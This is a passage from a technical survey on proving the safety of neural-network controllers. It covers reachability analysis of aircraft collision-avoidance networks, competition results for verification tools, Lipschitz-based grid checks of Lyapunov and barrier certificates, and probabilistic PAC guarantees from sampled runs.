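Clavière and colleagues bound the motion throughout each second by validated simulation, which solves the plant's differential equation numerically and adds a guaranteed bound on the error. They divide each second into ten steps to tighten the bounds on the motion. For the network, they use ReluVal to perform abstract interpretation, which takes a set of inputs and computes a set containing every possible output. They also record the current advisory with each box of states, because that advisory determines which network runs next.

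They applied the method to five of the original ACAS Xu networks, those for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. The intruder first appears on a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet around the ownship and then flies straight. They divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gives

629 × 316 = 198,764

starting cells. When the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight, and if necessary split those parts into eight again.

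After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, Clavière and colleagues had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The proof covers the time until the intruder leaves the circle, up to a limit of 20 seconds. They proved about 75% of states safe when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, compared with 85% to 100% for other directions. The remaining 9.7% of all starting states are not necessarily unsafe. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in those states.

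The starting states also seem to leave out some encounters. At each position on the circle, the intruder's starting headings span the half turn that points inward. A slower intruder straight ahead of the ownship and flying the same way has a heading that points outward, but the ownship can still catch up with it.

### What current tools achieve

Tools for this kind of analysis now compete every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from four tools on 12 problems. The tools no longer treat the state and the command as independent ranges. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input, then combines these with polynomial bounds on the plant's motion. CORA represents sets of states with polynomials, which can follow curved shapes more closely than boxes.

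The table shows how long three of the tools took on selected problems. An entry with only a time means the tool proved the requirement.

| Problem | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | Reach the goal within 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Stay within limits for 1 s | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
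| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | False (6.8 s) | False (6.1 s) | False (1.9 s) |
| Quadrotor drone | Settle at a set altitude within 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | Avoid an obstacle and reach the goal in 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | As above | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
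| Cartpole | Be balanced from 8 to 10 s | Smaller starting set only | Unknown | No result |

The fourth tool, immrax, is often the fastest, but it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per period. This changes the system enough that the single-pendulum controller, which meets its requirement with periodic updates, fails it with continuous ones.

For 10 of the 12 problems, at least one tool reached a verdict on every version, although one of the 10, VCAS, was simplified. Nobody has solved spacecraft docking or the full cartpole problem. CORA's partial result for cartpole covers 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach's partial result for the quadrotor covers a hundredth of the range in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

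In the VCAS problem, the aircraft start about 130 feet apart in altitude and must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot may choose from several accelerations after most advisories, but the tools analyse only one fixed choice at a time. If the pilot always picks the middle option, the requirement holds for the two slowest initial descents and fails for the two fastest. These failures do not contradict the earlier proof for VCAS, because the competition requires vertical separation while the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, but Julian and Kochenderfer require it only once horizontal separation is lost.

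The tools are much faster than the early methods, but the problems are still small. The networks have at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same verdicts as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### False alarms and growing bounds

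Over-approximation errors can build up from one step to the next. In the lane example, a second step of interval arithmetic without splitting gives a range of −2.25 to 3.75 metres, when the car is actually between 0 and 1 metre from the centre. The bound is now three times as wide as the starting range, although the true range has shrunk to half its starting width. Something similar happens in the docking problem, where CORA's simulations look stable but its reachable set "explodes over time".

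The mountain car experiment gives an idea of how much a proof can lose in this way. Julian and Kochenderfer added disturbances to the car's acceleration. Their method guaranteed that the car would reach the top with disturbances of up to 25% of the engine's full power. In simulations with the worst possible disturbances, the car still reached the top when they were as large as 50% of full power.

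If the bound on a cell's next states overlaps the cell itself, the analysis keeps that cell in the reachable set forever, even if the real car always leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until the overlap disappeared, which is why a problem with only two state variables needed so many cells.

When a controller chooses between separate commands, the number of command sequences to check can also grow quickly. If all five ACAS Xu advisories were possible in every cell, one starting cell would lead to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of advisories in 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by merging nearby boxes that have the same advisory until only five are left. However, the merged boxes are larger and contain more states that the aircraft can never reach.

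CROWN-Reach kept its bounds tight by splitting the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts. Engineers can also train the controller to be easier to verify. The robust navigation controller in the competition was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller.

### Proofs without a time limit

Most of these proofs stop at a fixed time. One way to remove this limit is to keep computing the reachable set until it stops changing, as Julian and Kochenderfer did. They caution that the set is not guaranteed to stop changing, although it did in all their collision avoidance experiments.

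VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are allowed in each state. Engineers use a logic for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions to prove that any controller that obeys the rule keeps the plant safe forever. A verifier then only has to prove that the network obeys the rule. This is an open-loop property, so the verifier doesn't have to follow trajectories.

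The braking network from the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose the car can slow down by b metres per second every second and makes a new decision every T seconds. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. If it does not brake now, it travels another v·T metres before its next chance. It may therefore put off braking only if

d ≥ v·T + v²/(2b).

A car that starts with enough room to stop and always follows this rule never hits the obstacle. With b = 8 and T = 0.5, a car moving at 12 metres per second needs 6 + 9 = 15 metres. The unrounded network does not brake at 14 metres, so it breaks the rule. A verifier would find this violation without simulating any motion.

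The rule contains v², while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a procedure that breaks polynomial conditions into linear ones. They proved safety for unlimited time in some vertical collision avoidance scenarios and listed the regions of counterexamples in others. The main limitation is that someone must first find a suitable envelope and prove it safe. This is easy for a braking car but can take considerable expertise for more complicated systems.

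### Undecidability

Clavière and colleagues point out that the safety problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear motion, whatever the controller, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such system. An algorithm can still prove that a particular system is safe, as in the proofs described above, but a sound tool must sometimes answer "unknown".

Loose bounds are a more immediate obstacle in practice. JuliaReach could not verify the full docking problem, but it verified a version with half the range of starting velocities in 7.5 seconds. Over a fixed horizon, a system that is safe with some margin can in principle be proved safe with small enough cells, because the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. However, there may be far too many cells to compute bounds for, and a system that only just avoids the unsafe set lacks the margin this proof requires.

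A single sample can prove a system unsafe, so tools can often settle the unsafe cases by simulation. CORA first simulates the system from random starting states. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA computes rigorous bounds on that run to make sure that the violation is not a numerical error.

### Dependence on a model of the plant

Every step of the loop uses equations for the plant, and the proof covers only motion that those equations allow. The nominal HCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. The model used to create the decision table lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second and gives the ownship a range of turn rates for each advisory. It can include these manoeuvres because it weights unlikely ones by their probability, whereas a reachability proof must hold for all of them.

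Julian and Kochenderfer tested how far they could relax these assumptions. Slightly increasing the possible turn rates made a collision reachable in HCAS. They then retrained the networks to issue advisories more readily, and proved safety with turn rates that vary by 0.2 degrees per second in either direction. The retrained networks alerted more often. They could not prove safety when the intruder was as fast as the ownship, which is how Christensen and colleagues configure HCAS. In general, the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision.

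VCAS tolerated more variation. The proof still held when the vertical acceleration differed from its nominal value by up to 5 feet per second squared. It failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. Preventing a second reversal restored the proof.

Sensor error was harder to handle. To model position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged every HCAS cell before bounding the network. ReluVal then took about 100 times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns.

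Wider bounds of this kind can account for a slightly inaccurate model, provided that the possible size of its error is known. When the plant's equations are unknown, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, the error must be estimated from recordings, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

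## The view that samples plus a bound on slope make a proof

Reachability analysis computes a separate bound on the network and the plant for every cell. A simpler method evaluates one function at one point in each cell and uses the function's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast it can change, to bound its values in the rest of the cell. If the points are close enough together and an inequality holds at each of them with enough margin, it also holds everywhere between them.

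### The grid condition

Suppose the requirement is that g(x) ≤ 0 at every point x in a region. An engineer divides the region into cells of width d and evaluates g at the centre xᵢ of each cell. In the maximum norm, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so every point in a cell is within d/2 of the centre. If g has Lipschitz constant L in this norm, then for every x in the cell

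g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L·|x − xᵢ| ≤ g(xᵢ) + L·d/2.

It is therefore enough to check that

g(xᵢ) + L·d/2 ≤ 0 at every centre.

For example, suppose L = 4 and the highest sampled value is −0.1. The condition requires 4·d/2 ≤ 0.1, so the cells can be at most 0.05 wide. A square from −1 to 1 in both directions then needs 40 × 40 = 1,600 points. If the highest value were −0.01, the cells would have to be ten times narrower, and the square would need 160,000 points.

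A sampled value above zero is a real violation. A value between −L·d/2 and 0 is inconclusive, because g could still rise above zero elsewhere in the cell. The engineer can split that cell and sample the parts without changing the rest of the grid. Many papers use straight-line distance instead of the maximum norm. The corners of an n-dimensional cell are then √n·d/2 from its centre, so the condition uses √n·d/2 in place of d/2.

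The method is sound only if g is continuous and L is an upper bound on its slope. In ACAS Xu the choice of advisory jumps, so no finite L describes it. The condition could still apply to the scores, but these are steep. Damour and colleagues found a score that climbs by 15,000 within 5,000 feet, so a score can change by at least 3 per foot. The difference between two scores could change twice as fast, so a lead of 100 over the runner-up at a sampled point would guarantee the same advisory only within about 17 feet of that point. Most work of this kind deals with commands that vary continuously, such as torques and steering angles.

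### Lyapunov and barrier inequalities

A safety requirement concerns motion over time, but the grid condition concerns one function at one moment. Certificate functions connect the two. A Lyapunov function V must decrease everywhere except at the equilibrium, where the system should settle:

g(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, u(x)) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

A barrier function B must never increase, which for a system that moves in steps from x to x⁺ means

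g(x) = B(x⁺) − B(x) ≤ 0.

In both cases g depends on the certificate, the plant and the network, so its Lipschitz constant has to combine the slopes of all three. For the Lyapunov condition, g is a product of ∇V and the plant's rate of change, and it can change because either factor does. This gives

L = H·M + G·(Pₓ + Pᵤ·K), where

- G is the steepest slope of V, and H is the fastest rate at which that slope changes
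- M is the plant's highest speed
- Pₓ and Pᵤ are the greatest rates at which the plant's speed changes with the state and with the command
- K is the Lipschitz constant of the controller network.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this formula with extra terms for disturbances and for a required rate of decrease. The stepwise barrier condition has the simpler formula L = L_B·L_F + L_B, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B and L_F is that of one step of the closed loop.

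For example, the lane-keeping network from the previous section outputs u = −x within a metre of the lane centre, and the car's sideways motion is x′ = u. If V = x², then G = 2, H = 2, M = 1, Pₓ = 0, Pᵤ = 1 and K = 1, so L = 2·1 + 2·(0 + 1·1) = 4. Direct calculation confirms this, since g(x) = 2x·(−x) = −2x² has a slope of magnitude 4 at one metre from the centre.

A trajectory can leave a square even if V decreases throughout it. The check does not cover states outside the square, so it does not prove that every state inside returns to the equilibrium. Engineers therefore look for a level c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the square. Since V cannot rise there, no trajectory that starts in this set can leave it. This set is the certified region, and it is usually smaller than the square.

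### The region around the equilibrium

The grid condition always fails close to the equilibrium. In the lane example it becomes −2xᵢ² + 2d ≤ 0, which holds only at centres at least √d from the equilibrium. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the check fails within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Reducing that distance to 1 centimetre requires cells a tenth of a millimetre wide. No cell width reduces it to zero, because g(0) = 0 leaves no margin. Every Lyapunov function has this problem, since V cannot decrease where the plant stands still.

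The usual solution is to leave a small region out of the check and accept a weaker conclusion. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the equilibrium and prove that the state eventually comes close to the equilibrium and stays close. The weaker conclusion matters little for their plants, because persistent disturbances would keep the state from settling exactly anyway. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, also exclude a small neighbourhood and acknowledge that the result does not establish convergence to the equilibrium itself.

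Varying the cell size keeps the excluded region small with a reasonable amount of computation. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a grid arranged in layers around an excluded central cube. The cells in each layer are three times as wide as those in the layer inside it. A cell that fails may be too large for its local Lipschitz bound, so the method splits it into 3ⁿ smaller cells, where n is the number of state variables.

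Layers help because g is flatter near the equilibrium. In the lane example, its slope within a cell is at most 4 times the distance from the lane centre to the cell's far edge. Checking everything from 1.2 centimetres to 1 metre on both sides of the centre would take about 13,000 equal cells with L = 4 throughout. Four layers with local slopes need only 24 cells, which result when each of the eight original cells fails once and is split into three.

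A separate argument can cover the centre. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that a plant close to its equilibrium behaves almost like a simpler system of its leading terms. A bound on the difference between the two proves that the function decreases in the inner region, and a solver checks the shell around it. Together, these steps prove that the system converges to the equilibrium. For example, if the plant is x′ = −x + x², then V = x² gives g(x) = −2x²·(1 − x). This is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, so algebra proves the decrease near the equilibrium, where a grid cannot.

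### Earlier grid checks

The search for Lyapunov functions by computation long predates neural controllers. Wei and colleagues trace it to the 1950s and describe later methods based on linear programming, first for switched linear systems and then for nonlinear ones. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) cite a 2024 method for the stepwise systems common in digital control. It divides the state space into triangles and uses Lipschitz constants to extend a check at the corners to the whole triangle. They also build on a 2022 method for continuous motion that repeatedly refines a grid. Stepwise barrier functions are also used in safe reinforcement learning, which keeps a controller within safe limits while it learns by trial and error.

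Neural certificates must be checked after training because training penalises violations only at sampled states. A network can reach zero penalty and still violate the certificate's inequalities between those states. Much of the early work on neural Lyapunov functions used SMT solvers for this check. These are general-purpose programs that either find a counterexample or prove that none exists. SMT solvers become very slow as the number of state variables grows, and recent grid methods are meant to replace them.

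### Fewer samples for a barrier function

Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduce the number of samples by spacing them further apart where the system is well inside the safe region. Their barrier function h is negative inside that region and zero at its edge. The condition to prove is

h(x⁺) − h(x) ≤ −ā·h(x),

where ā is a constant between 0 and 1. Since h is negative inside, the right-hand side is positive, and the system may drift towards the edge. It cannot cross, because the condition is the same as h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ā)·h(x) ≤ 0.

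At the sampled states they demand more, with a smaller constant a and an additional margin δ:

h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ) ≤ −a·h(xᵢ) − δ.

They then divide the region into bands according to the value of h. The proof works if every state in a band is within a distance ε of a sample in the same band, where

ε ≤ (δ + (ā − a)·|h|) / (L_h·L_F + (1 − ā)·L_h).

Here |h| is taken at its smallest value in the band, and L_h and L_F are the Lipschitz constants of h and of one closed-loop step. This is the grid condition again, with the margin in the numerator and the combined slope in the denominator. The margin grows with |h|, so the samples can be sparser in the interior.

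The test system has two state variables and moves in steps of 0.1 seconds. It is unsafe within 0.4 of the origin or more than 2.8 from it, and a small neural network serves as the barrier function. With a = 0.2, ā = 0.4, δ = 0.01, L_h = 1.6854 and L_F = 1.4325, the formula requires a sample within about 0.0034 of every state near the edge, but only within about 0.042 in the innermost band. Uniform spacing would need 2,788,210 samples. With 32 bands, 273,676 were enough, and the check took 15 seconds on a laptop. Raising ā to 0.8, which lets the system approach the edge faster, reduced the number of samples to 111,581 and the time to under 6 seconds.

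The weak point is L_F. The proof requires an upper bound on this constant, but Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate it from the steepest change between sampled pairs of states, which can only give a lower bound. Their result therefore holds only if their estimate, 1.4325, is high enough, and checking more states against the same condition would not reveal that it was too low.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

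An engineer can avoid estimating the network's part of L by fixing a limit on it before training. Wei and colleagues restrict each hidden layer so that it can never increase the distance between two inputs. They then scale the input and output so that the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most a chosen number γ, whatever weights training produces.

Limiting the network's slope makes it less flexible. The restriction matters less than it seems for a Lyapunov function V, because multiplying V by a positive number does not affect whether it is valid. However, a very low limit does not make the proof easier, because it shrinks the margins in the same proportion as the slopes. A flatter function is also harder to train.

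Their verifier also uses limits on curvature. Suppose a function of one variable has a sampled value of −0.1. If we know only that its slope is at most 4 in magnitude (L = 4), the function must be negative within 0.025 on either side of the sample. If we also know that the slope at the sample is 1 and cannot change by more than 4 per unit of distance, that distance grows to 0.085. The verifier starts with one large rectangle and keeps halving the longest side of any rectangle it cannot yet prove.

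Wei and colleagues trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for six systems. The table gives the time needed to verify that the Lyapunov function, as a two-layer network, decreases. dReal is an SMT solver widely used for this purpose.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | About 989 s in two runs, over 1 h in two |
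| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | About 107 s in one run, over 1 h in three |
| Cartpole | 4 | 13 s | Over 4 h |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 506 s | Over 6 h |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | Over 12 h |

Their times come from a graphics processor, which dReal cannot use, but hardware explains only part of the difference. Their method still verified the cartpole in 89 seconds on an ordinary processor. Halving the slope limit γ for the robot arm's Lyapunov function, from 1 to 0.5, also reduced the time for that check from 9.5 hours to 5.1.

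For the pendulum, the new method's certified region covered 72% to 75% of the state space, depending on the number of layers. An earlier neural method covered 29%, and a standard linear design covered 23%. For the unicycle, the new method covered 62% to 64%, compared with 44% for the earlier neural method and 51% for the linear design.

Two details limit what these results prove. First, the verifier can accept a condition that holds only within a small tolerance, though this doesn't affect the proof if the required rate of decrease is larger than the tolerance. Second, the other slopes in L come from the plant's equations, so the proof depends on a model of the plant, as reachability proofs do.

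Ledesma Martin and Pauli use slope limits differently. Their best-performing network, called a PLNet, computes

V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network with both a minimum and a maximum slope, μ and ν. The minimum ensures that G(x) moves away from G(0) as x moves away from 0. V is therefore at least ½μ²·|x|² and at most ½ν²·|x|², so it is positive away from the equilibrium by construction. Nobody has to check that inequality, even close to the equilibrium. For the decrease condition, they use an optimisation solver to bound the worst case in each cell, which is closer to the region-based methods of the previous section than to a grid of samples.

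They first prove the condition on a square and then add rings of fixed width around it until a proof fails. On an inverted pendulum, this expanded the PLNet's certified area from an average of 132 to 821, in units of radians times radians per second. A simple quadratic function reached 324. The pendulum is an easy case because its motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque. On a path-tracking vehicle, the quadratic function's expanded area was larger, at 56 compared with 24 for the PLNet.

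The slope limits also affect the certified region. With μ fixed at 0.5, reducing ν from 16 to 1 increased the pendulum's expanded area from 232 to 1,511, although each setting had only one run. A low ratio of ν to μ makes the level sets of V rounder, so larger ones fit inside the square.

### The railway study

Liu and colleagues apply a grid condition to railway substations that share an overhead line. Each additional substation adds one state variable. The table compares their method with three others by the estimated percentage of the operating range from which the system recovers.

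| Method | 3 substations | 4 substations | 5 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with Lipschitz constants | 22 s, 51% | 295 s, 53% | 2,361 s, 63% |
| Neural Lyapunov function with an SMT solver | 72 s, 41% | 3,664 s, 46% | Failed after 13.5 h |
| Sum of squares | 4 s, 22% | 52 s, 30% | 1,201 s, 48% |
| Linear matrix inequalities | 130 s, 22% | 6,651 s, 24% | 10,928 s, 2% |

The grid method uses the plant's full equations. The sum-of-squares method is faster, but it replaces the sine terms in those equations with polynomials, so its result applies to an approximate system.

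However, the grid check is not the proof that the study presents it as. At every mesh point, it requires

∇V·f < −L_V·(1 + L_f)·h,

where h is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest mesh point. Liu and colleagues take L_V from the steepest slope of V at the mesh points and L_f from the plant's behaviour at the equilibrium. V may be steeper between mesh points, and the plant may respond more sharply elsewhere.

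The formula can also give too low a slope. If V = x² and the plant is x′ = −2x, with x between −1 and 1, then L_V = 2 and L_f = 2, so the formula gives a combined slope of 6. But ∇V·f is −4x², and its slope reaches 8. The formula uses L_V where the full expression has H·M, and these need not be equal.

The problem is visible at the equilibrium, where ∇V·f is zero. Liu and colleagues do not exclude any region around it, so if the combined constant were a true upper bound, any mesh point within h of the equilibrium would fail the check. They report that the function stays below the required threshold, which is possible only if the constant is too low or the mesh has a gap around the equilibrium.

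The certified regions are therefore best read as estimates. The hardware tests support them, but for only six starting points. Liu and colleagues subjected each of the three systems to two short-circuit faults, and the substations returned to their normal phase angles every time.

### When only transitions are available

The grid condition never uses the plant's equations to evaluate B(x⁺) − B(x). It needs only the state x⁺ that follows x, and an engineer can observe that by starting the system at x and letting it run for one step. Samari and colleagues describe how this leads to a certificate for an unknown plant:

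1. Start the system at states that cover the region, so that every state is within a distance ρ of one of them, and record where it goes in one step.
2. Choose the certificate's coefficients to make the highest sampled value of g as low as possible. Call this value m.
3. Check that m + L·ρ ≤ 0.

If the last step succeeds, the inequality holds with certainty at every state. If it fails, the engineer needs more samples or a different form of certificate. This check comes last because m is not known until the certificate has been chosen.

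This method requires some knowledge of the plant, because L includes the plant's slope. Two plants can agree on every recorded transition while one behaves dangerously in between, and only a limit on the slope rules that one out. The limit must come from physical knowledge or a separate estimate. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025), for example, estimates the constants from data for each subsystem of a large network. Its margins for unseen states only have to balance across the whole network.

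Samari and colleagues point out that the method suits simulators best, because few real machines can restart from thousands of chosen states. The number of transitions needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, ran a method of this type on a jet engine model with two state variables. It needed 257,149 transitions and about 85 minutes. They calculated that a system with four state variables would need at least 10¹⁹ transitions.

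Rickard and colleagues use the same reasoning to cover the gaps in time between samples in recordings of continuous motion. If a recording has a sample every t seconds and the plant's top speed is M, the state moves at most M·t between samples. The rate at which B changes can therefore differ from its recorded average by at most L·M·t, and they add this amount to the required margin. This covers the gaps within recorded trajectories, but their guarantee for unrecorded trajectories is probabilistic.

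The proof above assumes that the recorded transitions are exact. Measurement errors are manageable if they have a known limit e. An error of up to e in both x and x⁺ can change the computed value of B(x⁺) − B(x) by up to 2·L_B·e. It also means that the true starting state may be up to e away from where the grid places it. The condition becomes

m + 2·L_B·e + L·(ρ + e) ≤ 0.

In the first example of this section, m was −0.1 and L was 4. If L_B = 2 and the measurements are accurate to 0.01, the two error terms use up 0.08 of the 0.1 margin. The cells must then be 0.01 wide instead of 0.05, so the square needs 40,000 samples instead of 1,600. If the measurements are accurate only to 0.0125, the errors use up the whole margin, and no number of samples is enough.

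Disturbances to the plant need a similar allowance. If a random push can move the next state by up to w, a recorded transition shows the effect of only one push, and the worst push could lead to a state up to 2w away from the recorded one. This adds 2·L_B·w to the left-hand side. Wei and colleagues make the same point about model errors, noting that their guarantee is only as strong as the limit on the error. With a hard limit the conclusion is certain, but if the limit holds with 99% confidence, so does the conclusion. Many common models of noise, including the normal distribution, have no hard limit.

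## The view that a measured probability is enough

If disturbances follow a normal distribution, a large enough one could put the plant anywhere after a single step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that the reachable set is then the whole state space, so no proof covering every disturbance can show that the plant avoids danger. Engineers can still run the system many times from random starting states, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run fails.

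The simplest version of this method needs no equations for the plant, no Lipschitz constant and no access to the network's weights. The number of runs it needs doesn't depend on how many state variables the plant has.

Proofs that cover every case can also be too loose to use, even when the noise has a known limit. Huang and colleagues compared their method with a worst-case method that encloses every plant model consistent with the data and the noise limit. On a linear system with five state variables, the worst-case sets had on average 47 million times the volume of theirs, or about 34 times the width in each direction. With a simpler kind of noise, the ratio of volumes was only 2.6. The larger sets give a stronger guarantee because they cover every noise sequence within the limit, while the smaller ones have to cover only 95% of trajectories.

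### Accuracy and confidence

If one drive in 100 ends in a collision, an engineer who runs 100 test drives has a 37% chance of seeing none, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A set of test drives without collisions is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it is large enough to make such luck unlikely.

For this reason the guarantees contain two probabilities. The accuracy ε is an upper limit on the violation probability, the chance that a new run fails. The confidence is 1 − b, where b is the chance that the samples were so unrepresentative that this limit is wrong. A complete statement is "with confidence 1 − b, the violation probability is at most ε". Statisticians call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

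The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the run the guarantee covers. A whole trajectory counts as one sample, however many states it contains, because each state depends on the one before.

### Three ways to calculate the limit

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares the holdout method, scenario optimisation and split conformal prediction. All three can be applied to a car that is supposed to stay near the centre of its lane for ten seconds.

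**Holdout.** The engineer already has an estimate, for example that the car stays within 0.5 metres of the centre, and tests it on M fresh runs. If k runs leave that range, the limit on the violation probability is the value of ε that solves

Σ C(M, j)·εʲ·(1 − ε)ᴹ⁻ʲ = b, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of M. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the violation probability is ε. With no failures it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴹ = b, so

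ε = 1 − b^(1/M).

| Limit on the violation probability | b | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 13,809 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 20,713 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 14 billion |

Raising confidence by making b a thousand times smaller takes only 50% more runs, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The last row matters for aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. If each run were an hour of flight, the test would take 14 billion hours.

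A single failure in 13,809 runs raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.1% to about 0.12%. If the engineer then changes the controller, the test has to start again with new runs, because the old ones have influenced the design.

**Scenario optimisation** uses the same samples to determine the range and its guarantee. The engineer runs the car N times and computes the smallest range that contains all the results. If n adjustable numbers describe the range, the limit is the same as in a holdout test with n − 1 failures. A range with two adjustable ends therefore needs about 16,700 runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at b = 1 in a million. An ellipse in two dimensions, with five adjustable numbers, needs about 23,400.

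The engineer may also discard the k most extreme runs to get a smaller range, but this weakens the limit or requires more samples. The theorem that covers discarding requires the problem to be convex, which it can be when fitting boxes and ellipses but may not be for more irregular shapes.

**Split conformal prediction.** The engineer starts with an estimate and resizes it. This takes three steps:

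1. Run the car K more times and give each run a score, here its greatest distance from the lane centre.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores.
3. Set the new range to the score in position (K + 1)(1 − α), counted from the smallest and rounded up.

With 100 runs and an error rate of 5%, this is the 96th smallest score, or the fifth largest. If that score is 0.43 metres, the new range extends 0.43 metres on either side of the centre.

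The usual guarantee is that a new run stays in range with probability at least 95%, averaged over all the sets of 100 runs the engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one set. Huang and colleagues calculate a 43.6% probability that the true coverage for a single set is below 95%. Using the second largest score instead of the fifth largest reduces this to 3.7%. Achieving 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs, and longer runs don't reduce that number because each run gives only one score.

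The stricter guarantee makes the sets larger. In the five-dimensional example, it increased their volume by 27% with 100 runs, but by only 3% with 5,000.

### How the three methods compare

Dietrich and colleagues prove that, for the same tests and the same number of failures, the limit from the holdout method is always lower than the one from conformal prediction. This is because conformal prediction requires the engineer to choose the error rate before seeing the data. An engineer who uses the observed number of failures instead needs a guarantee that holds for every number that might have occurred, from 0 to K, which means dividing b into K + 1 parts. They say that an earlier comparison of the methods overlooked this requirement.

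They also show that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation can produce identical sets. Both methods can start from a fixed shape, score the samples, drop the highest scores and shrink the shape to fit the rest. The resulting sets are identical if the parameters make both methods drop the same number of scores.

Their test system is a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of chaotic motion. They enclosed its reachable states in an ellipse based on 1,500 samples and then tested the ellipse, with b at one in a billion:

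| Fresh samples | Holdout limit | Conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

These holdout limits correspond to about 5 failures in 1,500 samples and about 50 in 15,000, so the actual failure rate was roughly 0.35% in both tests. The extra samples brought the limit closer to that rate, but no number of samples could bring the limit below it.

Dietrich and colleagues next used conformal prediction and scenario optimisation to shrink the ellipse, which had an area of about 19.5. The target error rate was 5%. With 72,347 samples, both methods reduced the area by 2.6. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2 and scenario optimisation by only 0.2.

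The conformal set is smaller, but its guarantee is weaker, so it is not a better result. With so few samples, its true error rate could be as high as 10%, whereas the 5% limit holds for the scenario set. The difference in size is also partly due to a simplified formula, which allowed only six samples to be discarded when the exact condition would have allowed 15.

They recommend the holdout method for a tight limit with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for designing a set and certifying it with the same samples. Conformal prediction is useful for correcting a poor initial estimate, but if an engineer also needs a PAC guarantee, scenario optimisation with discarding makes an equivalent correction with fewer samples.

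### A padded hull around random samples

All these limits depend on how often each starting state occurs. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, avoid this dependence, although they also use random samples. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose M random starting states from the permitted set.
2. Run the system from each one and record where it ends up.
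3. Draw the convex hull of the results and extend it outwards by a distance ε.

If the samples are dense enough, the extended hull will, with high probability, contain every reachable state. Here ε is a distance, and the only randomness is in the engineer's choice of samples. The result therefore holds for any pattern of starting states in operation, provided they stay in the permitted set.

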